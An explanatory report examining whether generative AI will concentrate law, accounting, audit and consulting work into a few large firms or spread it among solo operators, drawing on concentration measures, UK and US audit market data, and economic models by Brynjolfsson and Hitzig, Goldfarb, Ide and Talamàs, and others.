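# Does AI concentrate professional services into a few firms or fragment them into solo operators?

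## What professional services are and how concentration is measured

Professional services are expert work sold to clients, including law, accounting, tax, consulting and audit (an independent check of a company's accounts). Clients pay mostly for judgment and for documents, such as a contract, a tax return or a plan for merging two factories. Generative AI, software that writes text and code and does analysis on request, can now do a growing part of this work. The work might end up with a few large firms or spread among solo operators, professionals who run a practice with no employees. Judging between these forecasts requires knowing why professionals work in firms and what to count to see whether firms are growing or breaking up.

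### How a traditional firm earns money

A large law, accounting or consulting firm is shaped like a pyramid. Partners own it, win the clients and are responsible for the work, while junior staff put in most of the hours. The firm pays juniors a salary and charges clients for the juniors' time, and the partners keep the difference. Leverage is the number of junior staff per partner.

In an invented example, a junior bills 1,600 hours a year at $250, which brings in $400,000, and costs the firm $250,000 in salary, office space and insurance, leaving $150,000 for the partners. A partner makes $300,000 from two juniors and $1.2m from eight. Suppose AI then halves the hours the juniors' tasks take. If the firm still charges by the hour and finds no new work to fill the time, each junior brings in $200,000 and loses the firm $50,000. If the firm charges a fixed price per task and clients keep paying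 it, four juniors can do the work of eight, and the partner's profit on the same $3.2m of work rises from $1.2m to $2.2m, less the cost of the AI. The gain lasts until competitors cut their fixed prices.

Leverage, the number of staff per partner, grows with firm size. Among the hundred largest US accounting firms, those with revenue above $1bn have far more staff per partner and higher revenue per partner than the smaller ones, according to Accounting Today's *Inside the 2025 Top 100 Firms*.

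The pyramid also trains juniors through repetition and gives the firm a pool from which to pick its next partners. James O'Dowd, who runs the firm Patrick Morgan, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms’ Talent Model* (2026) that AI undermines both functions, because it now does the research, first drafts and reconciliations on which juniors used to train. His article is an opinion piece without figures, and its implications for firm size are mixed. O'Dowd thinks AI raises the return on exceptional individuals and lowers the return on scale, which ought to help small practices. But he expects the advantage to go to firms that build their expertise into software, which usually helps big firms because software is expensive to write and cheap to copy.

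### Why there are firms at all

None of this explains why the partner and the juniors belong to one organisation, since a partner could hire a freelance researcher for each case and a freelance drafter for each contract. Economists still start from the answer in Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), which is that inside a firm a manager assigns the work and nobody has to negotiate each task. The paper describes Lancashire cotton weavers who could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit, and so work much as solo operators do. Coase observed that more often somebody coordinates these things without using prices.

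Firms do some work in-house because buying it on the market has costs. They have to find an outside supplier, vet them, agree a contract and supervise the result. Economists call these transaction costs, though Coase called them "marketing costs" (Essential Scholars, 2023). Without these costs, according to Econlib, firms would not exist and people would trade with one another. Managing people inside a firm also has costs, so on Coase's reasoning a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it outside.

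This theory alone doesn't predict how AI will affect firm size, because AI can lower either cost. An AI system that finds and checks freelancers lowers the cost of buying outside, which favours smaller firms, while one that lets a manager keep track of three times as many people lowers the cost of organising inside, which favours larger ones. Coase wrote in 1937 that whether an invention like the telephone enlarges or shrinks the firm depends on which of the two costs it cuts more.

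Economies of scale are a separate reason for firms to be large. They exist where the average cost of a service falls as the firm sells more of it, usually because a large cost stays the same whatever the volume. A research database that costs $10m to build costs $10,000 per professional in a firm of 1,000 and $1m per professional in a firm of ten. If an AI supplier, a company that develops and sells access to AI models, rents out an equivalent tool by the month, the small firm's disadvantage largely disappears and the economies of scale shift to the supplier.

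### Four measures that can disagree

People who say that a market is "consolidating" may be referring to any of four measures. The number of firms counts a solo operator the same as a firm of 50,000. Headcount is how many people work in each firm, revenue is what each firm earns, and market share is a firm's revenue as a percentage of the whole market's. AI makes headcount and revenue more likely to diverge, since a firm can sell more with fewer people. There are already small signs of this in US accounting. Accounting Today reported that revenue per employee rose slightly in every size group while many of the largest firms laid off staff in 2024, often from consulting.

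Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's revenue. The four-firm share, the percentage that the four largest firms hold between them, is the easiest measure to read, but it takes no account of how those four divide their part or of what happens below them. The Herfindahl index uses every firm. One squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

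H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single firm has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms has an index near 0. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which covers mergers, defines a highly concentrated market as one with an index above 1,800.

An invented market worth $1,000m illustrates the differences. At first, two firms earn $200m each, ten earn $40m each and 200 solo operators earn $1m each. Some years later, two firms earn $350m each, three earn $20m each and 240 solo operators earn $1m each, while the total stays the same.

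| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 212 | 245 |
| Solo operators' share of revenue | 20% | 24% |
| Mid-sized firms' share | 40% | 6% |
| Two largest firms' share | 40% | 70% |
| Four-firm share | 48% | 74% |
| Herfindahl index | about 962 | about 2,464 |

This market fragmented when measured by number of firms, but two firms took it over when measured by revenue. The index changes so much because squaring market shares gives the big firms nearly all the weight. Before the change, the two largest contribute 2 × 20² = 800 points, the ten mid-sized firms 10 × 4² = 160, and the 200 solo operators together only 2. The number of solo operators could double and the index would barely change. For the same reason, it responds little to a roll-up, in which an investor buys many small firms and combines them into one. Merging 100 of the solo practices would leave 99 fewer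 firms but raise the index by only 99 points.

The US Census Bureau's tables on the size and concentration of firms cover only firms with payroll, so they leave out practices with no employees, which the Bureau counts in a separate series. Leaving the solo operators out of the invented market reduces it from 12 firms to five. The two largest firms' share of revenue rises from 50% to 92%, and the index rises from 1,500 to about 4,260. The payroll tables alone therefore make the market look more concentrated than the one clients face.

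### Four possible outcomes

In the invented market, the largest firms and the solo operators both grow while mid-sized firms lose share. This is one of four outcomes that AI could produce. In another, a few firms take revenue from everyone else, so the number of firms falls while the four-firm share and the Herfindahl index rise. In a third, work moves to solo operators, so the number of firms rises and both concentration measures fall.

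The remaining possibility is that clients do the work themselves. Coase's question applies to buyers as well as sellers, and a company whose own small legal team can draft with AI has less reason to pay an outside firm. This is hard to see in the usual figures because they count only work that is sold. Suppose that clients in the invented market, at the start, brought in-house half of the work they bought from the ten mid-sized firms. The market would shrink to $800m, and the two largest firms' share would rise from 40% to 50% without any increase in their sales. Every measure of share therefore needs to be read alongside total revenue. The exception is audit, which many companies cannot bring in-house because the law requires them to have an outside auditor.

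### The market today

Audit is the best documented of these services because regulators register the firms, and it is very concentrated at the top. Mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four large networks, the "Big Four" of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In the United States they audit about 90% of "large accelerated filers", which include the largest listed companies, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). Other firms audit most of the smaller companies, and in total 230 audit firms serve 6,286 companies registered with the securities regulator. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the total market value of US public companies. One would expect the share by value to be higher, so the two figures probably cover different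 sets of companies.

The UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reports in *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) that in 2024 the Big Four carried out 87% of the audits of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, and earned 98% of the fees. The fee shares were 27% for PwC, 24% each for Deloitte and KPMG, and 23% for EY. Squaring and adding these shares gives a Herfindahl index of about 2,410, well above the American threshold of 1,800. The same calculation using the number of audits gives a little under 2,000. Fees are more concentrated than audits because a few audits are very large, with the ten largest bringing in 31% of all FTSE 350 fees. In 2024, 29 of these companies changed auditor, all from one Big Four firm to another.

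Audits are less concentrated in the wider group of "public interest entities", which adds other listed companies and many banks and insurers. Firms outside the Big Four did 40% of these audits in 2024, up from 22% in 2020, but earned only about 9% of the fees. Whether the Big Four are losing their dominance therefore depends on whether one counts audits or fees.

In UK audit, the number of firms and the dominance of the largest, measured by clients, have both fallen, whereas both rose in the invented market. The number of registered audit firms fell from 5,007 in 2020 to 3,760 in 2024, according to the FRC's *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2025* (2025). It fell another 9% in 2025, to 3,421, as Umesh (2026), in *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline*, reports from the regulator's next edition. The Big Four's share of public-interest audits fell over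 much the same period. The two series cover different parts of the market, though. Most registered firms audit private companies, and a firm that gives up its registration can still do tax and bookkeeping.

The middle of the market wasn't shrinking in these figures either. Total fee income in 2024 grew by 1.2% at the Big Four and by 9.8% at the other firms that audit public interest entities. The five largest of these other firms raised their share of FTSE 250 audits from about 13% in 2024 to nearly 18% in 2025. Such growth can come from mergers as well as from winning clients.

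In accountancy as a whole, the apparent trend depends on how firms are defined. The UK had 40,605 accountancy firms in March 2026, up 1.6% on the year and the first rise since 2019, according to official figures reported in *UK accountancy firm numbers rise for first time since 2019* (Umesh, 2026). That suggests fragmentation, but the number of sole practitioners has fallen by nearly a third since 2019, which suggests the opposite. All of the rise came from limited companies, which increased by 790. "Sole practitioner" is a legal form, and an accountant who works alone through a limited company counts as a company. Some former sole practitioners may therefore still be working alone, but figures for legal form don't show how many.

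The data on law and consulting are weaker. The United States had 1.37 million active lawyers in 2025, up from 1.35 million a year earlier, according to the ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025). That total includes government lawyers and in-house counsel as well as lawyers in private firms, so it doesn't show what share practise alone. Finding that share requires a count by size of practice. The lack of one is a serious gap in the baseline, because one of the forecasts predicts a rise in solo practice.

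Consulting requires no licence, so there is no register of consultants, and independents without employees are missing from the payroll tables. The split between the largest firms and the independents is therefore uncertain. The FRC figures do show how income from non-audit work, which mixes consulting with tax and other advice, changed at the larger firms. In 2024 this income fell by 5% at EY's UK firm, was flat at Deloitte and KPMG, and grew by 1% at PwC. It grew by between 5% and 10% at BDO, RSM, Grant Thornton and Forvis Mazars, the next four firms by size.

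These trends are a poor test of AI's effect. The number of registered audit firms was already falling by 2021, before generative AI came into wide use, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to AI changes that were already under way. Difference-in-differences takes the change over time in a group that an event affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group it affected less. Suppose the income of solo contract drafters rose by 2% after a new AI tool came out, while that of solo trial lawyers, whom the tool barely affected, rose by 10%. The method would put the tool's effect at minus 8 percentage points, assuming the two groups' incomes would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

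## Economic models that predict larger or smaller firms

Trends that began before generative AI make its effect hard to find in the data, so several economists have turned to theory. They start with a reason firms exist, change the factors AI seems likely to affect, and work out what happens to the firm. Their predictions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what AI does with people's knowledge.

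### Who should own a practice

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most direct argument for larger firms in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy, because much of the necessary knowledge is held by people on the spot. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people cannot easily write it down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether Hayek's argument still holds if AI can collect this knowledge and process it in one place.

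The model has three parties, a headquarters and two local managers, and each manager works with one asset, such as a café. In a law firm, the headquarters is the firm's management, the managers are two partners, and the assets are their practices, meaning the files, staff, lease and name. The parties first decide whether headquarters will own both practices or each partner will own her own. Each party then chooses how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning how a client's business works. Finally, they earn money together and divide it.

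All three parties cooperate in the end, whoever owns the practices, but ownership determines what each could do if the others walked away, and so how much it can bargain for. A partner who expects to keep more of what her effort produces will make more effort. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this theory of the firm in 1986 and 1990.

The model divides the money using the Shapley value, which pays each party what it adds on joining the venture, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Headquarters and two partners can join in six orders. In two of them, a given partner joins last and completes the firm. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other partner. In the other three, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce by herself, because partners can work together only through headquarters. So she receives a third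 of what her extra effort adds to the whole firm, a sixth of what it adds when she works with headquarters alone, and half of what it adds when she works on her own.

The choice of owner then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ ≥ 1, is the value of an extra bit of effort when both practices are under joint direction, divided by its value when only one is. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value, between 0 and 1, that the partner could realise without headquarters.

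Take an invented case in which an extra hour spent learning a client's business adds $600 to what the partner and headquarters can earn from her practice, and α is 0.3, so that she could earn $180 of it without them. If she owns the practice, she gets a sixth of $600 and half of $180, which makes $190. If headquarters owns both practices, she has nothing to work with on her own and that part of her reward disappears. But her hour with headquarters is now worth λ times $600, and her sixth of it comes to $100 × λ. Her third of what the hour adds to the whole firm is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ is greater than 1.9, and the general condition is

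λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters' incentives are always stronger when it owns the practices, so once λ passes the threshold, all three parties have more reason to make an effort under central ownership, and the firm earns more. The threshold varies a lot between kinds of work. A divorce lawyer who could keep 90% of the value of her effort on her own has a threshold of 3.7. A specialist in the tax side of mergers, whose advice is worth little without the corporate and antitrust lawyers, might keep only 10% and have a threshold of 1.3.

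The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a λ below the threshold doesn't prove that partners should own their practices. With λ at 1.5 in the example, central ownership cuts the partner's reward from $190 to $150, but it can still be better if headquarters' effort matters more than hers, for instance because headquarters builds a system that every partner uses. One of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's worries, that centralisation will weaken people's incentives to build up their skills, best fits cases below the threshold, because partners' incentives improve above it.

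The model also concerns ownership and decision-making, which are different from market share. A roll-up of ten small law offices centralises them but, in a large market, barely changes the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict both larger firms and more concentrated industries. But their model contains one firm and no competitors, clients or prices, so for market concentration they rely on an extrapolation from the model and on data about earlier computing.

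### When knowledge cannot leave the person who holds it

The model so far assumes that headquarters could run a practice as well as the partner could. Hayek argued that it can't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add his objection to the model by giving each manager a second asset, local knowledge, without which the practice is worthless. For example, a partner may know which of a client's directors really makes the decisions, or which clauses the client will give up in a negotiation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first assume that this knowledge is inalienable, meaning that only the manager can own it.

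This removes the advantage of central ownership. Headquarters may own both practices, but when it bargains with one partner it can't use the other's practice, because it lacks the knowledge that makes that practice work. Without the coordination gain, the partner in the example gets $100 for her extra hour instead of the $190 she would get as an owner. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so local ownership is better however large λ is. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café example, a manager who owns the shop and the ovens benefits from learning the neighbourhood's tastes even if she later falls out with the franchiser, while a manager who owns nothing loses that benefit.

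AI changes the answer by codifying tacit knowledge, turning it into data or software that people can copy and move. A system can learn from the partner's drafts, emails and call transcripts without her having to write a manual. What it learns may be codified for machines but not for humans, which *Transformative AI and Firms* (Talamàs, 2026) calls "machine tacit knowledge". Once headquarters can own the knowledge together with the practice, the two behave like a single asset and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

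Codification therefore removes an obstacle to central ownership but is not itself a reason for it. If combining practices gains little and partners do well alone, the partners may still be the better owners. The model also leaves out that a partner who expects the firm to copy her knowledge can keep it out of the firm's systems, for example by phoning clients instead of writing to them. Partners who have to agree to the change of ownership might also want to be paid for agreeing.

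Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will resist codification, especially in rare cases with little data and in judgments that depend on reading people. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They also list legal limits, including professional licensing, rules on human oversight, and liability and insurance rules for AI that legislators have yet to write. Better AI alone doesn't weaken these limits. But a licensing rule that keeps a human in charge of a decision does little to stop a large firm from employing that human, so licensing restricts automation more than it restricts how many offices a firm can own.

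### A headquarters with limited attention

Even if headquarters could obtain every partner's knowledge, somebody would have to make use of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N offices and let headquarters process at most K̄ of them. Assuming the offices are alike, central ownership is better if

λ > (N / K̄) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

With two offices and a headquarters that can process both, this reduces to the earlier condition. With ten offices and α = 0.3, the second bracket is 1 + 0.3 × 11/9, or about 1.37. λ must then exceed about 1.37 if headquarters can process all ten offices, and about 2.73 if it can process only five. The table also covers a headquarters that can process only two, and partners who are more capable on their own.

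| Offices headquarters can process, out of ten | Threshold for λ if α = 0.3 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.83 | 9.89 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.98 |

AI raises K̄ because models can take in more documents at once and search large collections for what is relevant, and do both faster and more cheaply. In a law firm, management might be able to follow every matter in every office each day instead of seeing a monthly summary.

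The thresholds for low capacity are so high partly because the comparison is only between a headquarters that owns all ten offices and one that owns none. An office that headquarters owns but cannot process yields no coordination gain, and its manager can no longer do without headquarters. A real headquarters with attention for five offices could buy five and leave the others independent. Limited attention may then lead to a medium-sized firm, an outcome Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not examine.

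### Goldfarb's reply

University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb wrote *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published comment on the model. He accepts that AI may centralise organisations in this way but sees at least three forces that push in the other direction.

His most damaging objection is that if AI can copy tacit knowledge, it can copy headquarters' knowledge too. In a franchise, he points out, headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge, in marketing and in managing suppliers, while the local outlet follows a manual. A franchisee who has headquarters' know-how might no longer need the franchise. The same could happen in law and accounting. A large firm's advantages include its precedents, its sense of what a deal of a given size should cost, and its methods for staffing a big case. A solo operator whose AI system has absorbed comparable material from many sources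 has less reason to belong to the firm.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that if headquarters' knowledge also becomes transferable, "the logic can run the other way", and local ownership can become feasible where it was not before. They add that central ownership remains more attractive where coordination matters a great deal and managers can do little alone. That is a fair reading of the model, but much professional work doesn't meet those conditions. Two lawyers drafting wills in neighboring towns gain almost nothing from joint direction, whereas the teams on a cross-border merger gain a lot.

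Goldfarb also argues that AI may let one person do what used to take a department, and he cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. In the model this amounts to a higher α, and the table shows its effect. If headquarters could always process all ten offices, raising α from 0.3 to 0.8 would lift the threshold from 1.37 to 1.98. But if the same AI also raised headquarters' capacity from five offices to ten, the threshold would fall from 2.73 to 1.98, even though partners would be more capable. Even with α at its maximum of 1, it would fall to 2.22. In this example, doubling what headquarters can process outweighs any gain in what partners can do alone. The partners' gain would matter more if headquarters had never been short of attention, which is probably the case in a firm of ten or twenty professionals.

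Goldfarb makes a related argument that does not fit the table. Online platforms such as Amazon's marketplace and Shopify give small sellers logistics, payments and analytics while the sellers keep ownership of their businesses. If a platform can do for solo lawyers what a large firm's management does, including billing, insurance and referrals between specialists, the lawyers can coordinate without common ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not model such a platform.

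Goldfarb's last force is diffusion. About 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, and he notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why access would be limited. In his account, individuals benefit only if AI developers compete and regulators allow open models. Adoption figures are weak evidence here, however, because a large firm may have the same chatbot as an individual plus thirty years of its own files, and that advantage matters more for firm size than the number of users.

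Goldfarb's reply has no equations, so it can't show how strong these forces would have to be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that one person will run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this prediction as one sign that AI may amplify concentration, but Goldfarb replies that it could equally represent "radical decentralization", since such a company would have only one worker despite having the revenue of a large firm.

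### Juniors, seniors and exceptions

In another family of models, firms exist because experts' time is scarce. Luis Garicano introduced the idea in 2000, and economists call these firms knowledge hierarchies. Less knowledgeable people try each problem first and pass on the ones they can't solve, so experts spend time only on those. Law and accounting firms divide work similarly between associates and partners.

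Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version. Each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. A senior who answers a junior's question spends h units of time on it, whether or not she knows the answer. A junior with knowledge z asks about a share 1 − z of her problems, so one senior can support

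n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

juniors. This is the leverage of a traditional firm, derived from the time it takes to help people. If each question takes half a unit of the senior's time and juniors can solve half of their problems, she can support four of them. With a senior who can solve 90% of problems, the five together solve 3.6, compared with 2.9 if each worked alone. Juniors who could solve 80% of problems would need her less, and she could support ten.

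Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same knowledge, which any firm can rent on the same terms. They first assume the agents are autonomous, meaning an agent can do everything a person with the same knowledge can do, including working on problems and advising others. Computing power is plentiful enough that human time remains the scarce resource. Firms have no fixed costs and at most two layers. Under these assumptions, they prove that the effect on firm size, measured by output, depends on how much the AI knows compared with the people in the firm.

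If AI has about as much knowledge as a junior had before it arrived, firms become smaller and less productive. AI agents do junior work cheaply, so the most knowledgeable seniors move to supervising them. The remaining juniors must get help from less knowledgeable seniors, some of whom were juniors until recently. If AI has as much knowledge as a senior had, firms become larger and more productive. Expert advice becomes cheap, so the least knowledgeable seniors lose their advisory role and return to routine work.

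In their illustrations, Ide and Talamàs assume that knowledge is spread evenly across the population, each question takes half a unit of time, and the AI can solve either 42.5% or 85% of problems. Solving the equations for these values shows that, before AI, the line between juniors and seniors falls at people who can solve about 76% of problems.

| What people do | Before AI | AI solves 42.5% | AI solves 85% |
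|---|---|---|---|
| Work under a human senior | 76.4% | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Work under an AI adviser | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Advise human juniors | 23.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Supervise AI agents only | 0% | 30.0% | 4.8% |
| Work alone without AI | 0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Output of the largest firm (problems solved) | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |

With the weaker AI, about 41% of people have no human colleagues. They either supervise only AI agents or work entirely alone. Before AI, everyone has human colleagues, because Ide and Talamàs restrict the illustration to cases where helping takes little enough time for everyone to join a team. The remaining human teams also shrink, from an average of 3.2 juniors per senior to 2.5. This is the clearest theoretical support for a move to solo operators.

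With the stronger AI, teams led by a human grow to an average of five juniors per senior, and another third of the population works in groups of two or three that share an AI adviser. But the firms with the highest output are one-person firms, in which a highly knowledgeable person supervises about 13 AI agents. That person could supervise 40 agents if the AI could solve 95% of problems, and 200 if it could solve 99%. Ide and Talamàs describe such firms as having scale but no mass. So their result that advanced AI makes firms larger is compatible with a few of the largest firms by output having no employees.

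But none of these firms has market power, because Ide and Talamàs assume many competing firms that all earn zero profit. Even a firm that supervises 200 agents holds a negligible share of the market, so the results don't show whether the Big Four will increase their share of audits. Ide and Talamàs also compare an economy before AI with one that has fully adjusted to it. If AI improves gradually and passes the line between juniors and seniors, the model suggests that firms would first shrink and then grow, but it doesn't describe the transition.

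Ide and Talamàs note that the line between basic and advanced AI is higher where the population is more knowledgeable or communication technology is better, so the same AI can count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one. The line probably also differs between kinds of professional work. An AI that outperforms most senior bookkeepers may only match a junior merger lawyer, in which case bookkeeping firms would grow and merger teams would shrink.

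Their evidence from professional services is thin. They cite a 2022 survey by Litera, a legal technology company, of more than 200 merger lawyers at firms with over 80 lawyers. Most agreed that automating routine work lets juniors concentrate on harder tasks, and many worried that juniors were losing chances to learn. These answers are consistent with AI pushing juniors towards senior work, but the survey comes from a company that sells such tools and doesn't show whether the firms got smaller.

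### AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs also study AI that can advise people but can't do the work itself, whether for technical reasons or because regulators forbid it, and their results on firm size change considerably. An advisory AI that can solve very few problems goes unused. In their illustration, the threshold is about 36% of problems. Above the threshold, the AI always moves people from advisory roles into routine work, because firms need fewer seniors.

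If advisory AI is at the level of a junior, the smallest firms become smaller and the largest become larger. If it is at the level of a senior, both the smallest and the largest firms grow. Advisory AI never creates one-person firms with large output, because there are no AI agents for that person to supervise. The least knowledgeable people gain the most in earnings from advisory AI, while the most knowledgeable gain the most from autonomous AI. Total output is higher with autonomous AI.

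Law and audit fall between the two cases. Ide and Talamàs give the example of Harvey, a legal AI system that automates much document review and contract analysis but can't argue a case in court or deal with clients directly. A rule that a licensed professional must review and sign the work would prevent AI agents from working on their own, and perhaps from acting as the final adviser, but it would still allow one lawyer to supervise many agents that draft. It would thus preserve the arrangement that produces large one-person firms. Their maximum size would depend on h, because a lawyer who must read everything she signs can't supervise 200 agents.

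### Cheaper outsiders and cheaper insiders

The models above assume that people have a reason to work in the same firm. Coase's explanation was transaction costs, which AI might reduce directly. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider AI agents that search, negotiate and make deals on someone's behalf. They observe that an agent could do much of the work behind these costs very cheaply, and they expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy once agents do this work well.

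Legal services and freelance hiring are on their list of markets that should adopt agents early. A client usually knows less than the lawyer about what the work should cost or how good it is, and an agent could compare sources and look for discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. In freelance hiring, a person reads only a sample of the profiles, while an agent can evaluate thousands. Both changes should help little-known solo operators, because clients rely on a large firm's name partly as a substitute for this kind of checking.

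Shahidi and colleagues also expect adoption to depend on how complicated the buyer's preferences are. They give the example of a house, where the seller cares mainly about price and speed but the buyer cares about dozens of things that are harder to explain to an agent. By the same reasoning, an agent should find it easy to buy the review of a standard lease and hard to choose a lawyer to defend a company's chief executive. Agents can also make prices harder to compare and cause congestion. If asking for a quote takes no effort, a freelance accountant may receive hundreds of requests a day and have to pay for another agent to sort them.

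As with Coase's telephone, AI's effect on firm size depends on whether it cuts the cost of using the market more or less than the cost of managing employees. Suppose a firm needs a set of contracts reviewed. Using an employee takes $500 of her time and $150 of a manager's, or $650 in total. A freelancer charges $450, and finding, vetting, contracting with and checking him costs another $300, or $750 in total, so the firm uses the employee. If AI agents cut that $300 by two thirds, to $100, the freelancer costs $550 and the firm hires him instead. But if AI also cuts the cost of supervising the employee by two thirds, to $50, the two options cost the same.

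There are good reasons to expect AI to reduce the time that supervision takes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe this as AI raising the number of offices a headquarters can process. In a knowledge hierarchy, it lowers h, the time a senior needs to answer a junior's question. Ide and Talamàs point out that faster communication always moves people from advisory into routine work, because the best seniors can then supervise larger teams. If juniors solve half of their problems, halving the time it takes to answer a question doubles the number of juniors one senior can support, from four to eight. An AI that made seniors' answers quicker without doing any of the juniors' work would therefore make firms larger.

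Shahidi and colleagues do not model firm size or estimate which of the two costs will fall further. They do suggest that agents, by making small tasks cheaper, may lead people to take on things they would never have attempted, such as having a lawyer review a contract they would once have signed unread. The make-or-buy comparison leaves out this new work. Solo operators would do some of it, and the client's own AI would do some.

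They also suggest that if a supplier of agents needs to own the underlying AI model to succeed, the market for agents is likely to be as concentrated as the market for models already is. Thousands of independent accountants could then find their clients through two or three companies.

### The assumption behind each answer

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for larger firms requires that a firm keep the AI system trained on a professional's work when she leaves, and that she can't get the benefits of coordination from a contract or a subscription. Employment contracts and AI suppliers' data storage terms would do much to determine whether these conditions hold. A partner who could take a working copy of the system with her would have a high α, which would raise the threshold for central ownership.

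Goldfarb's answer depends on small practices being able to buy roughly the same AI as large ones. Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same agents on the same terms with no fixed costs. Their result then depends on whether the AI knows more than the least knowledgeable seniors and whether it may work without a person. If a firm instead had to spend $50m preparing its own data before the AI became useful, the one-person firms in their model could not afford it, and the economies of scale that the model leaves out would again favour the largest firms.

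Shahidi and colleagues argue that firms will shift towards outside specialists only if AI saves more on dealing with outsiders than on managing employees. Both savings are measured in dollars per task, so the shift should be greatest where finding and checking an outsider now costs more than managing an employee.

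## Earlier computing and market concentration across the economy

In the 1980s, management researchers argued that computers would move work out of firms and onto markets, as some forecasters now say AI agents will. Economists have since collected enough data to check the earlier argument.

### The prediction that computers would favour markets

*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) compares getting work done through a hierarchy, meaning a company's own staff or a single tied supplier, with buying it on a market from many competing sellers. Markets usually have lower production costs, because a specialist spreads equipment and skills over many buyers, but higher coordination costs, mainly the transaction costs of Coase's theory.

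Computers make information cheaper to handle, so they lower coordination costs both inside firms and between them. Malone and colleagues argued that markets would still gain more than firms, because coordination costs more in markets. An equal percentage cut in both costs therefore saves more money in markets. In the earlier example, a firm can use an employee for $500 plus $150 of supervision, or a freelancer for $450 plus $300 of searching and checking. If computers cut both coordination costs by 80%, the employee costs $530 and the freelancer $510, so the firm switches to the freelancer.

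Their main example was air travel, where computerised reservation systems had helped raise the share of bookings made through travel agents from 35% to 70%. The systems belonged to United and American Airlines, and at first favoured their owners' flights. Pressure from other airlines and the regulator ended this bias and made the market more open, but United and American still ran the systems and charged other airlines a significant fee.

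Malone and colleagues made an exception for products that are tailored to one buyer and hard to describe, for which they expected computers to strengthen hierarchies. Much professional work is like this, though reviewing a standard lease isn't.

### The 1994 finding of smaller firms

Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1991) then tested the prediction in a working paper, *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, which compared US industries by how much information technology (IT) capital they had. They used four measures of firm size, including employees per firm, and found that average size fell after an industry invested in IT. The effect was strongest after two to three years. The journal version, published in 1994, reports the same result and includes sales per firm among its measures.

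The lag makes it less likely that shrinking firms caused the investment, since the investment came first, but the two could still have a common cause. An industry under pressure to cut costs might buy computers and sell off departments in the same few years, and it would have sold the departments even without the computers.

Average firm size is also a poor guide to concentration. In the invented market where the two largest firms' share of revenue rises from 40% to 70%, average revenue per firm falls from $4.7m to $4.1m because 40 more solo operators enter. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the market was fragmenting.

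A firm's size also affects how much IT it uses. Research on individual firms can separate this effect from the effect of IT on size better than industry averages can. *Do Large Firms Become Smaller by Using Information Technology?* follows 277 manufacturers over nine years. As these firms grew, they had more to coordinate, so they bought more IT. The IT then lowered their coordination costs, and eventually the firms became smaller. Anyone who compared them at a single moment would find that large firms use more IT, and might wrongly conclude that IT had made them large.

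### Scale without mass

Results for the period after the mid-1990s suggest the opposite, and the usual explanation is that software copies a good process across many sites at little cost. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007) called this "scale without mass" in their paper of that title. Companies had always been able to open more branches, but head office had trouble making them all work the same way. From the mid-1990s they could buy enterprise software, which links functions such as sales, purchasing and stock control in one system, and a process changed in that system changes at every branch.

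In 2002 the pharmacy chain CVS was losing customers and found that 17% of prescriptions had problems at the insurance check. The system ran this check about an hour before pick-up, when the customer was no longer in the shop. CVS moved the check to when the customer handed in the prescription. Because the order of steps was built into its software, the company made the change in more than 4,000 pharmacies within a year.

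As with any fixed cost, the cost of designing a better process is lower per site when a firm has more sites. If the design costs $5m and installation costs $1,000 per site, a chain of 4,000 sites pays $2,250 per site, while a chain of ten pays $501,000 per site.

Buying the same software as a rival doesn't give a firm the rival's processes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's team attributed at least 80% of the cost of an enterprise software project to training and business practices specific to the firm. In 2000 the retailer Kmart announced a $1.7bn programme to adopt many of Wal-Mart's methods. It wrote off part of the investment the next year and declared bankruptcy in January 2002.

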